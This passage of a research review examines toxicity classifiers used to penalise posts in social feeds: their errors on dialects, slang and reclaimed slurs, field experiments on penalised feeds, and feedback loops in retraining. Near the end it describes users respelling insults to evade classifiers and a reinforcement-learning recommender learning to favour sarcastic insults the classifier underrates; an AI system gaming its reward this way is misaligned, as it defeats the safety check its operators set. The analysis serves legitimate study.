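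The young people's near-perfect scores partly reflect the test's design, because the researchers marked the models' answers against interpretations that young people had approved. The test also measured knowledge of vocabulary more than ability to moderate. A classifier that cannot define "skibidi" may still correctly give a post containing it a low toxicity score. Mehta and Giunchiglia add that false positives were 23% more common for expressions used in minority communities, but give neither the data nor the method behind that figure. The models tested are now several generations old.

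Li and colleagues looked for harm that adults miss. For 15 days, 66 Chinese participants aged 13–21 submitted messages that had hurt them, and three adults kept only those that they considered harmless. Participants also rated texts that adults had labelled harmless in public datasets. The resulting dataset contains 5,092 utterances.

The detection test was hard by design, because it left out every insult that adults could recognise. Judging by the published precision and recall figures, the young raters found about 57% of its texts toxic. A classifier that flagged everything would therefore have been right about 57% of the time, and one that flagged nothing, as the adults did, would have been right about 43% of the time. Perspective scored 44% and GPT-4o scored 61%. GLM-4, a Chinese language model, reached 73% after further training on the young people's ratings.

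Participants were less likely to call a remark toxic if it came from a friend or partner than if it came from a stranger. When a remark from someone close did hurt, they tended to rate it as riskier, especially if it came from family. Always treating banter between friends as harmless would therefore be right in most cases but miss some of the most painful ones. This comparison is shaky because the researchers counted every text from the public datasets as a stranger's, and those texts made up more than three quarters of the strangers' messages.

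Only five of the 66 participants were younger than 16, and more than half were 19 or older. Even within this group, older participants found more of the texts toxic than younger ones did. Neither this study nor Mehta and Giunchiglia's followed posts through a real teenage feed, so neither shows how many readers a post loses when a classifier misreads a joke. The Roblox study comes closer because it used real chat from games open to children, but chat messages aren't ranked the way posts in a feed are.

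### How far newer models have closed the gaps

Sabadin and colleagues compared five open systems in eleven languages. The systems ranged from a keyword list to two current guard models, which are language models trained to recognise unsafe text. More capable systems were better at telling hateful sentences from harmless look-alikes in nine of the languages, but remained near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Roman alphabet. The gap between the best- and worst-served languages therefore grew as the systems improved. The systems did worse than an individual native speaker in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. Two of the three authors work for Tuteliq, a safety company with a commercial interest in such shortcomings, though the systems and test sentences are public.

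Their results also show why counting only false positives can mislead. A classifier that can't interpret a language may flag nothing in it. Speakers of that language would then have no posts wrongly flagged, but all the abuse aimed at them would stay up.

Reclaimed slurs remain difficult to classify. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general language models, four moderation systems and Perspective on 300 posts containing the n-word, the f-word or the b-word. Members of the affected communities had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory, assuming that the author belonged to the group. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. WildGuard, a moderation system, flagged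 every reclaimed use as harmful, although its makers designed it to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

The systems' agreement with the community's majority verdict, measured by kappa, ran from −0.10 to 0.30 across all three words. It was worst for the n-word, where nearly every system did worse than chance. Disagreement among community members partly explains the low scores for the n-word. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, who collected the posts and labels for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), found a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.06, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. No system can agree closely with a majority verdict that a slightly different set of raters might have reversed. The general models in the test, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are also well behind the best models of late 2026, which the researchers did not test.

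Training may bias language models toward some dialects. Developers often train them using a reward model, which scores possible answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models matched human preferences 4% less accurately on texts in African American Language than on texts in White Mainstream English, and often gave the African American Language texts lower scores. A language model that acquires this bias in training could also show it when used as a toxicity classifier. The study did not test this, since it measured only the reward models and the direction in which they steer conversations.

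### Choosing different raters

The Chicago studies support using annotators who speak the language in question, but such annotators do not always agree. Once the Chicago team had young local consultants and a settled set of categories, two annotators labelled the same 3,000 tweets and reached a kappa of 0.94 for aggression. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues also recruited raters from the communities concerned, but agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.15 for the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word.

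The difference probably comes from how the raters worked. The Chicago researchers studied authors' profiles and earlier posts and met to discuss hard cases. Chance's raters had no training and judged posts in isolation, partly by whether they would report them. Local knowledge can settle what a phrase means, but people who share an identity may still disagree about whether it is acceptable. Chance also had only six to nine raters per word, all recruited through networks for AI researchers, so they may not be typical of their communities.

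For the f-word and the n-word, Perspective's scores matched the raters' answers more closely when the raters imagined that someone outside the group had written the post, so in effect it scored posts as if outsiders had written them.

### Keeping up with new meanings

Frequent relabelling helps only if the platform notices that a word has changed. Blevins and colleagues' classifier relied on a phrasebook that translated slang into standard English, but the phrasebook could not cover words that appeared later. Chang's team asked annotators for just 69 words strongly associated with aggression or loss. A program then searched about a million unlabelled tweets from the same network for words used in similar contexts, and scored each by its closeness to the starting words. A platform could repeat this step every month because it needs no new labels, but people would still need to notice when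 a starting word changed meaning.

A developer who uses a language model can change the prompt instead. Chance and Chang added a line to the policy of ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, stating that reclaimed language breaks no rule. F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average estimate of harm fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Under a subtractive penalty with λ = 0.5, reclaimed posts would gain 0.065 points and derogatory ones 0.03, so the change would also raise the scores of some abusive posts. Adding definitions to the prompt also raised F1 for GPT-4o and Gemma 2, but lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat.

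### Adding context

Information about the people involved improves accuracy moderately. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o the young person's age and gender, the sender of the message and other features of the text, its accuracy rose from 61% to about 68%. Qwen2.5 improved from 54% to 66%, and GLM-4 by less than one percentage point. The team chose these details by analysing the same dataset, so the gains may be smaller on other data.

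In Chicago, adding information about an author's recent tweets and contacts raised a classifier's F1 score for aggression from 0.38 to 0.42. Emotional words helped when they came from the previous two days, while the record of the author's general use of language worked best over 90 days. To get the same benefit, a platform would have to keep and analyse months of a teenager's posts when classifying a single post. It would also have to score each post separately for different readers, because a remark that the author's friends take as banter may insult someone else.

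### Building a model for one community

Chang and colleagues also tested how local a classifier's training text needs to be. They trained sets of word vectors, lists of numbers that represent each word based on the words that appear near it, on different collections of text and left the rest of the classifier unchanged.

| Text used for the word vectors | F1 for aggression |
|---|---|
| General Twitter posts | 0.29 |
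| Tweets in African American English | 0.27 |
| Tweets from the part of Chicago where the gangs were active | 0.31 |
| Tweets from the young people's own network | 0.38 |

Text in the right dialect was no better for training than general Twitter text, and text from the right part of the city was only slightly better. The main gain came from text by the network's own 279 accounts. A large platform has many groups of that size, and Chang's team expected language to differ from one gang to the next. A single model for "African American English" or "teenagers" would therefore lose much of a local model's advantage.

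A platform can get some of the benefit without a new model by setting a higher threshold for posts in a dialect that the classifier tends to score too high. Sabadin and colleagues warn that this also reduces protection for the dialect's speakers. On the invented platform, where one group wrote 950 harmless posts, cutting the group's false positive rate from 15% to 5% would spare about 95 of them. If 50 hostile posts use the same dialect, and the higher threshold lowers recall for them from 80% to 60%, ten more would escape the penalty, and many of their readers would be speakers of the dialect.

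## What happened when penalised feeds were tested on real users?

A penalty that misjudges many individual posts may still improve the feed as a whole. To test this, researchers have changed some people's feeds and compared those people with others whose feeds stayed the same. Outside researchers usually can't alter a platform's ranking, so they pay volunteers to install a browser extension. When a volunteer opens the feed, the extension intercepts the posts, sends their text to the researchers' server and displays them in the order the server returns. The control group has the same extension and the same short delay but sees the platform's own order.

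### A penalty on three platforms at once

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues report the largest of these experiments. It covered Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the US presidential election, and the analysis includes 9,386 adults. The team tested five ranking methods against the platforms' own. Two of them relied on Perspective's experimental attributes. One of these ranked posts and comments only by their bridging qualities, and the other also subtracted harm:

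S = B − ½P − ½T

B averages six scores for good qualities: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. P, which the team calls persuasion, averages the scores for fearmongering and stereotyping with a combined score for scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. T averages the scores for toxicity, identity attack, insult and threat.

Predicted engagement does not appear in this formula. It affected the feed only through the platform's choice of the first 50 or so posts, which the extension then reordered. Adverts and posts without text stayed where they were. The other posts moved by about 30% of the list's length on average, or 15 places in a list of 50, so this was a much bigger change than adding a small λp to a platform's existing score would have been.

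Splitting T into four classifiers divides the penalty among them, but doesn't protect a post that several of them score wrongly. Suppose someone calls a friend a fool, and the toxicity and insult classifiers both return 0.8 when the right score is 0.1. These errors cut the post's score by 0.7 × (⅛ + ⅛) = 0.175 points, slightly more than the ⅙ (0.167) that is the most a post can gain for telling a personal story.

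The main outcome was affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards supporters of their own party than towards those of the other. The method with the penalty lowered it by 0.042 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 48th percentile of the control group. The method that only promoted bridging content lowered it by 0.015, which was not statistically significant. Only a comparison between the two methods isolates the effect of the penalty, and the difference between them was not statistically significant, so the penalty may not explain the larger reduction.

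There are other reasons for caution about the penalty's effect. A method that inserted posts from reliable news outlets, without using a harm classifier, lowered polarization by 0.044. After a standard correction for testing five methods separately, the penalty's effect would probably fall just short of statistical significance. In the main test, which the team planned in advance, the five methods pooled together lowered polarization by a significant 0.027. This pooled effect was smaller and not significant among participants who had not used X in the weeks before, but leaving out X users also cut the sample by almost half.

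People in the penalty arm spent 0.48 minutes more per day on X, 0.37 minutes less on Facebook and 0.22 minutes less on Reddit, so their total time hardly changed. These changes are small, but participants spent only about 8.5 minutes a day on the three sites in the monitored browser. A full rollout could have a larger effect than the experiment found, because participants' phones, where most people do most of their scrolling, still showed the ordinary feeds. Across all five methods, the team found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party or support for political violence.

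Jigsaw partly funded the two arms that used Perspective, and its staff are among the authors.

### Demoting hostile politics on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested a harsher penalty on a narrower range of posts in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. *Science* published the study in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

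A small model picked out the political posts in a participant's "For You" feed. GPT-3.5 then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each post, such as whether it expressed dislike of the other party's supporters, support for partisan violence or opposition to working across party lines. A post with at least four yes answers counted as hostile. Before the experiment, about a third of the political posts in participants' feeds counted as hostile.

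The penalty moved the post down by its position times its number of yeses times ten, so a post in third place with four yeses fell 3 × 4 × 10 = 120 places. The typical participant viewed 94 posts a day, so few people scrolled far enough to see it, and views of hostile posts fell by 91%. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news site that the team "didn't remove anything" because of concerns about censorship. For most readers, though, a drop of 120 places has nearly the same effect as removal.

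The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and the first three days were a baseline with no changes. Of the 1,256 people who completed it, 727 took part in a test of reduced exposure to hostile posts and 529 in a parallel test of increased exposure. Each test had its own control group. The table shows the effects on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
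|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed afterwards | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Effects in both directions are good evidence that the classifier picked out posts that change how readers feel. The sizes of the effects are less certain, since the 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The effects on emotions had disappeared by the survey after the experiment, and nobody has tested whether the change in warmth lasts.

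The two tests also used the classifier differently. To increase exposure, the team added about 11 posts a day, chosen from the 100 eligible posts with the highest hostility scores. To reduce exposure, it demoted every post with four or more yeses, an average of 85 a day. The demoted posts were therefore much more likely to include borderline mistakes than the added posts.

Stray and colleagues compare their pooled effect of 1.5 degrees with Piccardi's 2.11, but the two studies measure different things. Piccardi's figure is the change in warmth towards the other party, while Stray's is the change in the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties. That gap shrank partly because people cooled towards their own party.

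Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in visits, time spent, likes or reposts. Hostile posts drew slightly fewer likes per view than other political posts (4.6% against 5.2%). A feed can therefore show many hostile posts because it favours political posts in general, even if hostility brings them no extra engagement.

The hostility scores came from an earlier study, *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023). Jia's team asked 1,380 Democrats and Republicans to read 60 real Facebook posts in a mock feed. Two researchers had scored the posts by hand. Putting the most hostile posts last lowered animosity towards the other party by 0.25 standard deviations compared with ranking by engagement. A chronological feed, which needs no classifier, lowered it by almost as much (0.23). When the team repeated the test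 with 558 people and scores from GPT-4, putting hostile posts last again had an effect of 0.25.

### Hiding toxic posts

For six weeks, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues used a browser extension to hide, rather than demote, text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube that a classifier marked as toxic. People whose feeds contained less toxicity used the platforms less, and their own writing became less toxic. Stray and colleagues cite the experiment as causal evidence that toxic content attracts engagement.

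The second result suggests that people partly copy the tone around them, but a similar pattern can appear when people simply use the platform less. In the Indian ranking experiment behind *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, users shared fewer toxic posts, mostly because they viewed fewer posts altogether and partly because they were less likely to share toxic ones. A drop in the number of toxic posts is therefore weaker evidence of changed behaviour than a drop in the average post's toxicity.

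Two much larger trials found no such effects. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) uses data from both trials, which took place on Nextdoor, a network where neighbours talk under their real names. Each trial included 100,000 members, half of them in a control group.

In the 2022 trial, Nextdoor hid a comment only after a member had reported it and the company's own model had scored it as likely to break the rules. By then many people had read it, so views of offensive comments fell by just 12%. Members could switch the hidden comments back on, but did so less than 1% of the times the option appeared. In the trial that began in November 2023, Perspective scored each English post or comment almost as soon as a member published it, and Nextdoor hid anything at 0.70 or above from the test group's newsfeeds. It also held back notifications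 that would have led people to the hidden posts. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%.

Even then, the researchers detected no change over 60 days in how often members visited, how much they posted or how many offensive posts they wrote. The trial was large enough to detect an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, so a large average effect on these behaviours is unlikely.

The Nextdoor experiment may have found no effects, unlike the earlier browser experiment, because Nextdoor's members saw little toxicity to begin with. In the month before the 2022 trial began, the control group viewed about two reported comments per person, out of roughly 330 comments. Removing nearly all of the reported comments therefore changes the feed very little. People who know that their neighbours can see their name and street may also be less inclined to copy a stranger's insults. The results don't show which explanation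 is right, but they make it unsafe to assume that hiding toxic posts will drive users away or make them kinder.

### Topics that disappear with the toxic posts

None of these experiments measured what else the penalties removed from the feed besides hostility. Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, studied this without changing anyone's feed. They took 5 million political tweets from a representative sample of US accounts, deleted those that Perspective scored above a threshold, and measured how the remaining tweets differed from the original set.

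To do this they turned each tweet into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then compared the collections before and after deletion using the Bhattacharyya distance, a standard measure of how far two distributions fail to overlap. If the embeddings have means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂, and Σ is the average of the two covariances, the distance is

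D = ⅛(μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) + ½ ln(det Σ / √(det Σ₁ · det Σ₂))

The first part grows when the average meaning shifts. The second grows when the range of meanings changes.

Deleting tweets at random hardly changed D. Deleting tweets with a toxicity score of at least 0.8 changed the collection about as much as deleting 4 of its 67 topics at random, and also narrowed its range of meanings. The change was about 20% as large as the biggest change the researchers could produce by deleting the same number of tweets.

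Even a perfect classifier would cause some of this distortion, because people discuss certain topics more angrily than others. Suppose two topics have 500 posts each, and a classifier correctly finds that 20% of posts on one and 2% on the other are toxic. Deleting only those posts leaves 400 and 490, so the angrier topic's share falls from 50% to about 45%. False positives would reduce its share further if posts on that topic also contained more harmless swearing or quoted slurs.

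Part of the change in D came from losing what the toxic tweets were about, as well as from losing their rude wording, which is what moderators want. Habibi and colleagues tested this by having a language model rewrite the toxic tweets politely and then putting them back. This reduced the distortion while keeping toxicity down. If the missing rudeness had been the only cause, the distortion would have stayed as large as before. In a separate test, they used embeddings from which they had removed any trace of toxicity, and also found that deletion shifted the content.

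These figures are for deleting posts, so a penalty that only halves a post's score would cause less distortion. Piccardi's 120-place drop would have nearly the same effect as deletion. The tweets had already passed Twitter's moderation, so the study measures what else a toxicity filter would remove.

### What the experiments say about classifier errors

All the user experiments measured the effect of a whole feed, with the classifier's mistakes included. That is the right measure for deciding whether readers benefit, but it can't show how many mistakes there were. Suppose a penalty demotes n posts in a reader's feed, and a share c of them are hostile. If demoting a hostile post changes the reader's warmth by a degrees and demoting a harmless one changes it by b, the total effect is

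n[ca + (1 − c)b]

An experiment measures only this total, not how many posts the penalty wrongly demoted. With n = 100 and b = 0, an effect of 1.8 degrees could mean that 90 hostile posts each contributed 0.02 degrees and 10 posts were wrongly demoted, or that 60 hostile posts each contributed 0.03 degrees and 40 were wrongly demoted.

To find c, someone has to label a sample of the demoted posts. Piccardi and colleagues did something like this for the model that identifies political posts, which had 92% precision and about 90% recall on 300 human-labelled posts. They did not run a similar test of GPT-3.5's hostility scores, but relied on Jia and colleagues, who had compared GPT-4's ratings of 200 Facebook posts with their own ratings and reported that GPT-3.5 did about as well.

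The total scores agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.75. Agreement on the separate questions varied much more.

| What the post promotes | Same rating as the researchers | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of the other party's supporters | 90.5% | 0.81 |
| Partisan violence | 90.0% | 0.73 |
| Avoiding contact with the other side | 77.5% | 0.69 |
| A biased view of political facts | 56.0% | 0.51 |
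| Undemocratic practices | 72.5% | −0.09 |

Uneven agreement with the researchers' ratings matters less in Jia's mock feed, which ranked posts by their total score, so one wrong rating moves a post only slightly. In Piccardi's experiment, a post with three features had no penalty, but wrongly detecting a fourth could move it down at least 40 places. The three features that GPT-3.5 found most often were dislike of the other side, avoiding contact with it and a biased view of political facts. GPT-4 had matched the researchers' ratings for biased views of political facts only 56% of the time.

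The prompt for that question was also broad. Its description of a biased message as one that may "discuss a controversial issue with a certain political stance" fits most opinion writing. A one-sided post about rent control could get a yes without being hostile, though it would need three more yes answers to be demoted. The system also produced misses by design, because the researchers' server recorded a no whenever GPT-3.5 took longer than eight seconds to answer a question.

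Stray and colleagues checked for false positives before their experiment and dropped Perspective's profanity, flirtation and sexual-content classifiers because these flagged too many constructive posts. They also dropped a nuance classifier, which mostly responded to comment length. For the remaining attributes, they report Jigsaw's results on benchmark comments. A comment with the attribute outscored one without it 86% of the time for affinity, the weakest classifier, and 97% for insult. These figures measure how well each classifier ranks comments, but they don't give the false positive rate for posts in the participants' feeds. Removing the profanity classifier should have helped people who swear harmlessly, but the formula kept the toxicity classifier, which overreacted to swearing in Kumar's study.

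Nextdoor's later trial can't settle the matter either, because it used Perspective's scores both to choose which posts to hide and to count views of offensive posts. The 95% fall in those views would have been just as large if half of the hidden posts had been wrongly flagged jokes between neighbours.

Jia's two mock-feed experiments come closest to directly testing whether errors weaken a penalty. Ranking the feed by the researchers' own scores had the same effect on animosity as ranking it by GPT-4's, 0.25 standard deviations. The model's mistakes therefore seem to have reduced the benefit to readers only slightly, if at all, although with only 558 people in the later experiment, a moderate reduction could easily have gone unnoticed. Neither experiment measured how the mistakes would have affected the people who wrote the posts.

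### Whose posts lost readers

A false positive mainly harms the person who wrote the post, but the participants in all of these experiments were chosen as readers. In the browser experiments, an author lost only the few readers who had the extension, so even someone whose posts were all misclassified would probably not have noticed.

As partial evidence of how the penalty was distributed, Piccardi and colleagues report that the classifier marked 34% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds as hostile and 29% of those in Democrats' feeds. The gap could reflect a real difference in what the two groups see, or the classifier could be rating one side's posts as more hostile than they are. Telling these apart would require human labels for posts from both groups' feeds. The figures are also grouped by the reader's party rather than the poster's, and people sometimes see posts from the other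 side.

Neither Piccardi's team nor Stray's breaks down the demoted posts by their writers' dialect, age or ethnicity. Stray's team could partly do this, since it recorded 196 million posts and comments that participants saw. It has also reserved its results on how much toxicity people saw for a companion study, so the present results show the penalty's effect on attitudes but not how much toxic content it kept from view.

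The choice of participants makes some errors especially hard to find. Everyone in the Stray and Piccardi experiments was an adult in the United States using a computer. Stray's team required people to do at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, and more than 250,000 people started the screening survey that produced the final sample. Piccardi's team accepted only Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5% political, a rule that excluded about a quarter of those it screened. About one in seven of its participants was Black. Nextdoor's later trial included members in Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia, but only those who used the site in English.

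No experiment included a typical teenager's feed, which is viewed on a phone and consists largely of posts by other teenagers. This matters because people tend to follow others who write like them. On the invented platform from earlier, the penalty wrongly demotes 6% of harmless posts overall. But a member of the group with the 15% false positive rate might have a feed where that group writes 80% of the harmless posts, and the penalty would then wrongly demote 13% of the harmless posts in that feed. If an experiment included few such readers, its average result could be good even though their feeds became much worse.

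Stray and colleagues compared white participants with everyone else and found the same effect on polarization across the five methods. They also asked whether people had recently had a meaningful connection with others on each platform, the survey question most likely to detect a loss of contact with friends. The index that includes this question did not fall significantly in the penalty arm, but it also covers useful information and bad experiences, so it could mask such a loss.

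## How do errors feed back into training and behaviour?

The field experiments tested fixed penalties for at most a few months. Platforms run their feeds for years and keep retraining their models on user behaviour and moderators' decisions, so a classifier's errors can alter the data used to train later models. They can do so by reducing an author's exposure and by changing which posts moderators label, how people write, and what the recommender learns to show.

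### Lost exposure

A recommender predicts how people will respond to an author's next post partly from how they responded to earlier ones. When it has few observations, it leans on the average for all authors. Suppose that average is 5% engagement, and the system gives it as much weight as 200 impressions (an impression is one showing of a post to one person). After n impressions at an engagement rate of r, its estimate is

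(200 × 5% + n × r) / (200 + n)

Suppose two authors both earn 10% engagement, but a classifier misreads one author's slang as abuse, so the feed shows that author's posts 100 times and the other's 500 times. If the engagement model starts with an estimate of 5% for every author and gives it the weight of 200 showings, it will predict 6.7% engagement for the penalised author and 8.6% for the other. The penalised author now ranks lower on predicted engagement as well. Repairing the classifier doesn't change this, because the engagement model never used the harm score.

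The next estimates depend on how the feed allocates impressions. If each author gets 500 more, the estimates rise to 8.8% and 9.2% and the gap almost closes. But if the feed recommends only authors with an estimate of at least 8%, the first author gets no new impressions and stays at 6.7%, even though 200 more would raise the estimate to 8%.

The loss falls on authors who are better than average. If an author's true rate is 2%, the estimate is 4.0% after 100 impressions and 2.9% after 500, so less exposure leaves the estimate further above the true rate.

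Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, analysed a loop in which exposure also changes the reader's interests. In their simulation, a click on an item slightly shifts the reader's interest in it, usually upwards for the items that come to dominate, and showing the item without a click shifts interest the other way. They prove that, under mild conditions, interest in such an item drifts without limit if the system keeps showing it. They also simulated five recommenders, each showing five items at a time. Four quickly narrowed to the five items that clicks reinforced most. The fifth chose items at random, and interests still drifted, but slowly. The proofs and simulations use invented users and include no harm penalty. A penalty would affect the loop by giving some authors' items fewer chances to be clicked.

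### The algorithm's part and the users' own

Aarushi Kalra's *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* offers field evidence on whether people's tastes follow their feeds in this way. Kalra worked with a TikTok-like Indian platform with about 200 million users. From February 2023, the platform gave about 2 million randomly chosen users a feed of randomly drawn posts, while a control group of 6 million kept their personalised feeds. The analysis covers 231,814 active users of the Hindi version.

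| Outcome over one month | Effect of a random feed |
|---|---|
| Toxic posts viewed | −27% |
| Toxic posts shared | −20% |
| Toxic posts shared per toxic post viewed | +18% |
| All posts viewed | −14% |
| Time on the platform | −35% |

Personalisation had concentrated toxic posts on the people who engaged with them. Among the fifth of users whose earlier feeds were the most toxic, the control group saw 38 toxic posts in a month, and a random feed cut that by 49%. Among the fifth whose earlier feeds were the least toxic, the control group saw ten, and a random feed added about three.

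People with random feeds shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw, and this increase was greatest among those who had previously seen the most toxic posts. That group also reduced its viewing the most and reported spending more time on other platforms. Kalra attributes the fall in exposure to toxic posts mainly to these users leaving the feed sooner. Based on the averages in the table, about half of the fall came from users viewing fewer posts overall, and the rest from a smaller share of those posts being toxic.

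Using a model fitted to the data, Kalra estimates that cutting exposure to toxic posts by 1% reduces sharing of those posts by only 0.16%. A survey of more than 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes and was precise enough to rule out a difference of five percentage points. Users' tastes therefore changed much less than in Jiang's simulation, which suggests that this kind of loop grows slowly, if at all, over a few months. However, the experiment switched off all personalisation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a harm penalty.

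### Selective labels

A platform retrains a harm classifier on new labels, most of which come from posts that the old classifier flagged or that users reported. In the earlier hypothetical example, the classifier flags 970 posts, of which 570 are harmless, and misses 100 hostile ones. If moderators review every flag, retraining can correct the 570 mistakes. But moderators see the 100 missed posts only if users report them. If the platform treats unreviewed posts as harmless, the missed posts enter the training data with the wrong label, and the next classifier learns to miss similar posts.

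User reports make up for classifiers' misses unevenly, because people can report only what they see and seldom report a cruel joke they enjoyed. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) describes a common measure called the proactive rate, the share of detected rule-breaking posts that algorithms find before users report them. The rate leaves out posts that nobody has found, so it can be close to 100% even when many go undetected.

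Wrong demotions can also go uncorrected. When a platform removes a post, it usually tells the author, who can appeal, and a successful appeal produces a corrected label. The author of a demoted post often doesn't know about the demotion, so they don't appeal.

In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), researchers agreed with 83.7% of 1,000 labels that Bluesky's service had applied. In 1,000 random posts, however, they found 4.5 times as many harmful posts as the service had labelled, a recall of only 22%. A developer who tested a new classifier only on the labelled posts would not discover how many harmful posts the service had missed. The median labelling delay was 7.1 seconds for "porn" and 8.4 days for "rude", so a model retrained every week would have few recent examples of rudeness. The study did not examine the effects of training on these labels.

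The selection of training data also distorts its vocabulary. Abusive posts often name the group they target, so words such as "gay" are more common in flagged posts than elsewhere. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2018 finding that a classifier trained on such data can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of models whose predictions change the data they later meet. Write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that appear once the model is in use. Retraining then follows the rule

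θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ)

where the loss measures prediction error. A model is "performatively stable" if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. The theory guarantees that retraining reaches such a point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is how far the data can move for a given change in the model, γ is how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β is how strongly the slope of the loss responds to changes. The conditions require each adjustment to lead to a smaller one. If they do not hold, retraining may never settle.

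Retraining a conflict forecasting model on the results of its own demotions can make a platform switch back and forth between demoting conversations and leaving them alone. Suppose 60% of conversations of a certain kind end in a personal attack, demoting them halves that rate, and the platform demotes whenever the forecast is at least 50%. The first forecast is 60%, so the platform demotes these conversations and only 30% end in attacks. The retrained model forecasts 30%, so the demotions stop and the attack rate returns to 60%. Retraining on those results starts the cycle again.

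A penalty that grows smoothly with the forecast can let the forecast settle where a threshold would keep it flipping. For example, if a forecast of p lowers the attack rate to 0.6 × (1 − p/2), a forecast that starts at 60% moves to 42%, 47% and then 46% over successive rounds of retraining, and stays there. The swings shrink because each change in the forecast changes the attack rate by only 0.3 times as much. They would grow if the attack rate changed by more than the forecast did.

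When a penalty prevents the outcome a classifier predicted, the prediction looks wrong. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes the same problem in US school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then help them.

Repeated retraining may converge on a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which, when ε is above γ/(2β), the only stable model is also the worst one, judged on the data it produces. Retraining converges whenever ε is below γ/β, so between these two values it reliably leads to the worst model. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate predictions are always achievable when predictions affect outcomes, but often undesirable. For example, if readers forget an author whom the feed has hidden for months, a forecast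 of 2% engagement can come true, even though the author would have earned 10% with normal exposure.

These results are all proofs. Perdomo and colleagues supplement them with a simulation that combines real data with invented responses. Their basic theory assumes that the data depend only on the current model. The two-author example violates that assumption, because the gap in the estimates outlasts the penalty that caused it. Kehrenberg and colleagues cover extensions in which the data also depend on the past.

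### Writers adapt

People who notice a penalty may write differently. A hostile writer gains from disguising an insult if the points recovered are worth the effort. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.5, a respelling that lowers the classifier's output from 0.8 to 0.2 recovers 0.3 points, and doubling λ doubles that gain.

Once moderators recognise the new spelling, the developer adds it to the training data, and people who use it harmlessly begin to get flagged. The hostile writers then switch to another spelling. According to *DriftGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to detect such changes, overall statistics may barely move while a classifier gets worse at catching one kind of harm. Suppose 50 of the invented platform's 500 hostile posts adopt a new code, and recall for those 50 falls from 80% to 10%. Overall recall drops only to 73%, and the number of flags falls from 970 to 935. Extra posts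 on a busy news day could hide that drop in flags.

Harmless writers also have an incentive to change how they write to avoid the penalty, and this can make the classifier's error worse even if nobody is trying to deceive it. Suppose a group writes 950 harmless posts and 50 hostile ones in a dialect that the classifier scores too high. If the writers switch to standard English for half of the harmless posts but none of the hostile ones, the hostile share of posts in the dialect rises from 5% to 9.5%. A classifier retrained on these posts could score the dialect even higher, which would push more people to abandon it.

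People adapt faster when they can see what a classifier does to their posts. The Roblox players who respelled words could see the filter mask their messages, whereas an author on a ranked feed sees only a smaller audience, which could have many causes. Professional creators are likely to learn first, because someone who posts ten times a day can compare results and work out what escapes the penalty, while someone who posts once a month can't. People don't always adapt. Nextdoor's members kept writing offensive posts at the same rate after the site began hiding them, perhaps because they hadn't noticed.

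The feedback loop weakens when writers respond to penalties by dropping the hostility instead of disguising it. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* observes that many people who break a rule don't mean to and won't do it again once the platform has told them. Demoting a post without telling the writer loses that benefit, but it also gives less information to people trying to evade the classifier.

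### A recommender that learns around the classifier

Ranking a fixed pool of posts already favours those whose harm the classifier understates. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning, which tries out choices and repeats those that earn a high reward, can also learn where such posts come from. This example uses the reward introduced earlier, R = observed engagement − λp, with invented figures.

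| Type of post | Engagement | Classifier's output p | R at λ = 0.5 | R at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly chat | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.25 |
| Open insult | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| Sarcastic insult | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

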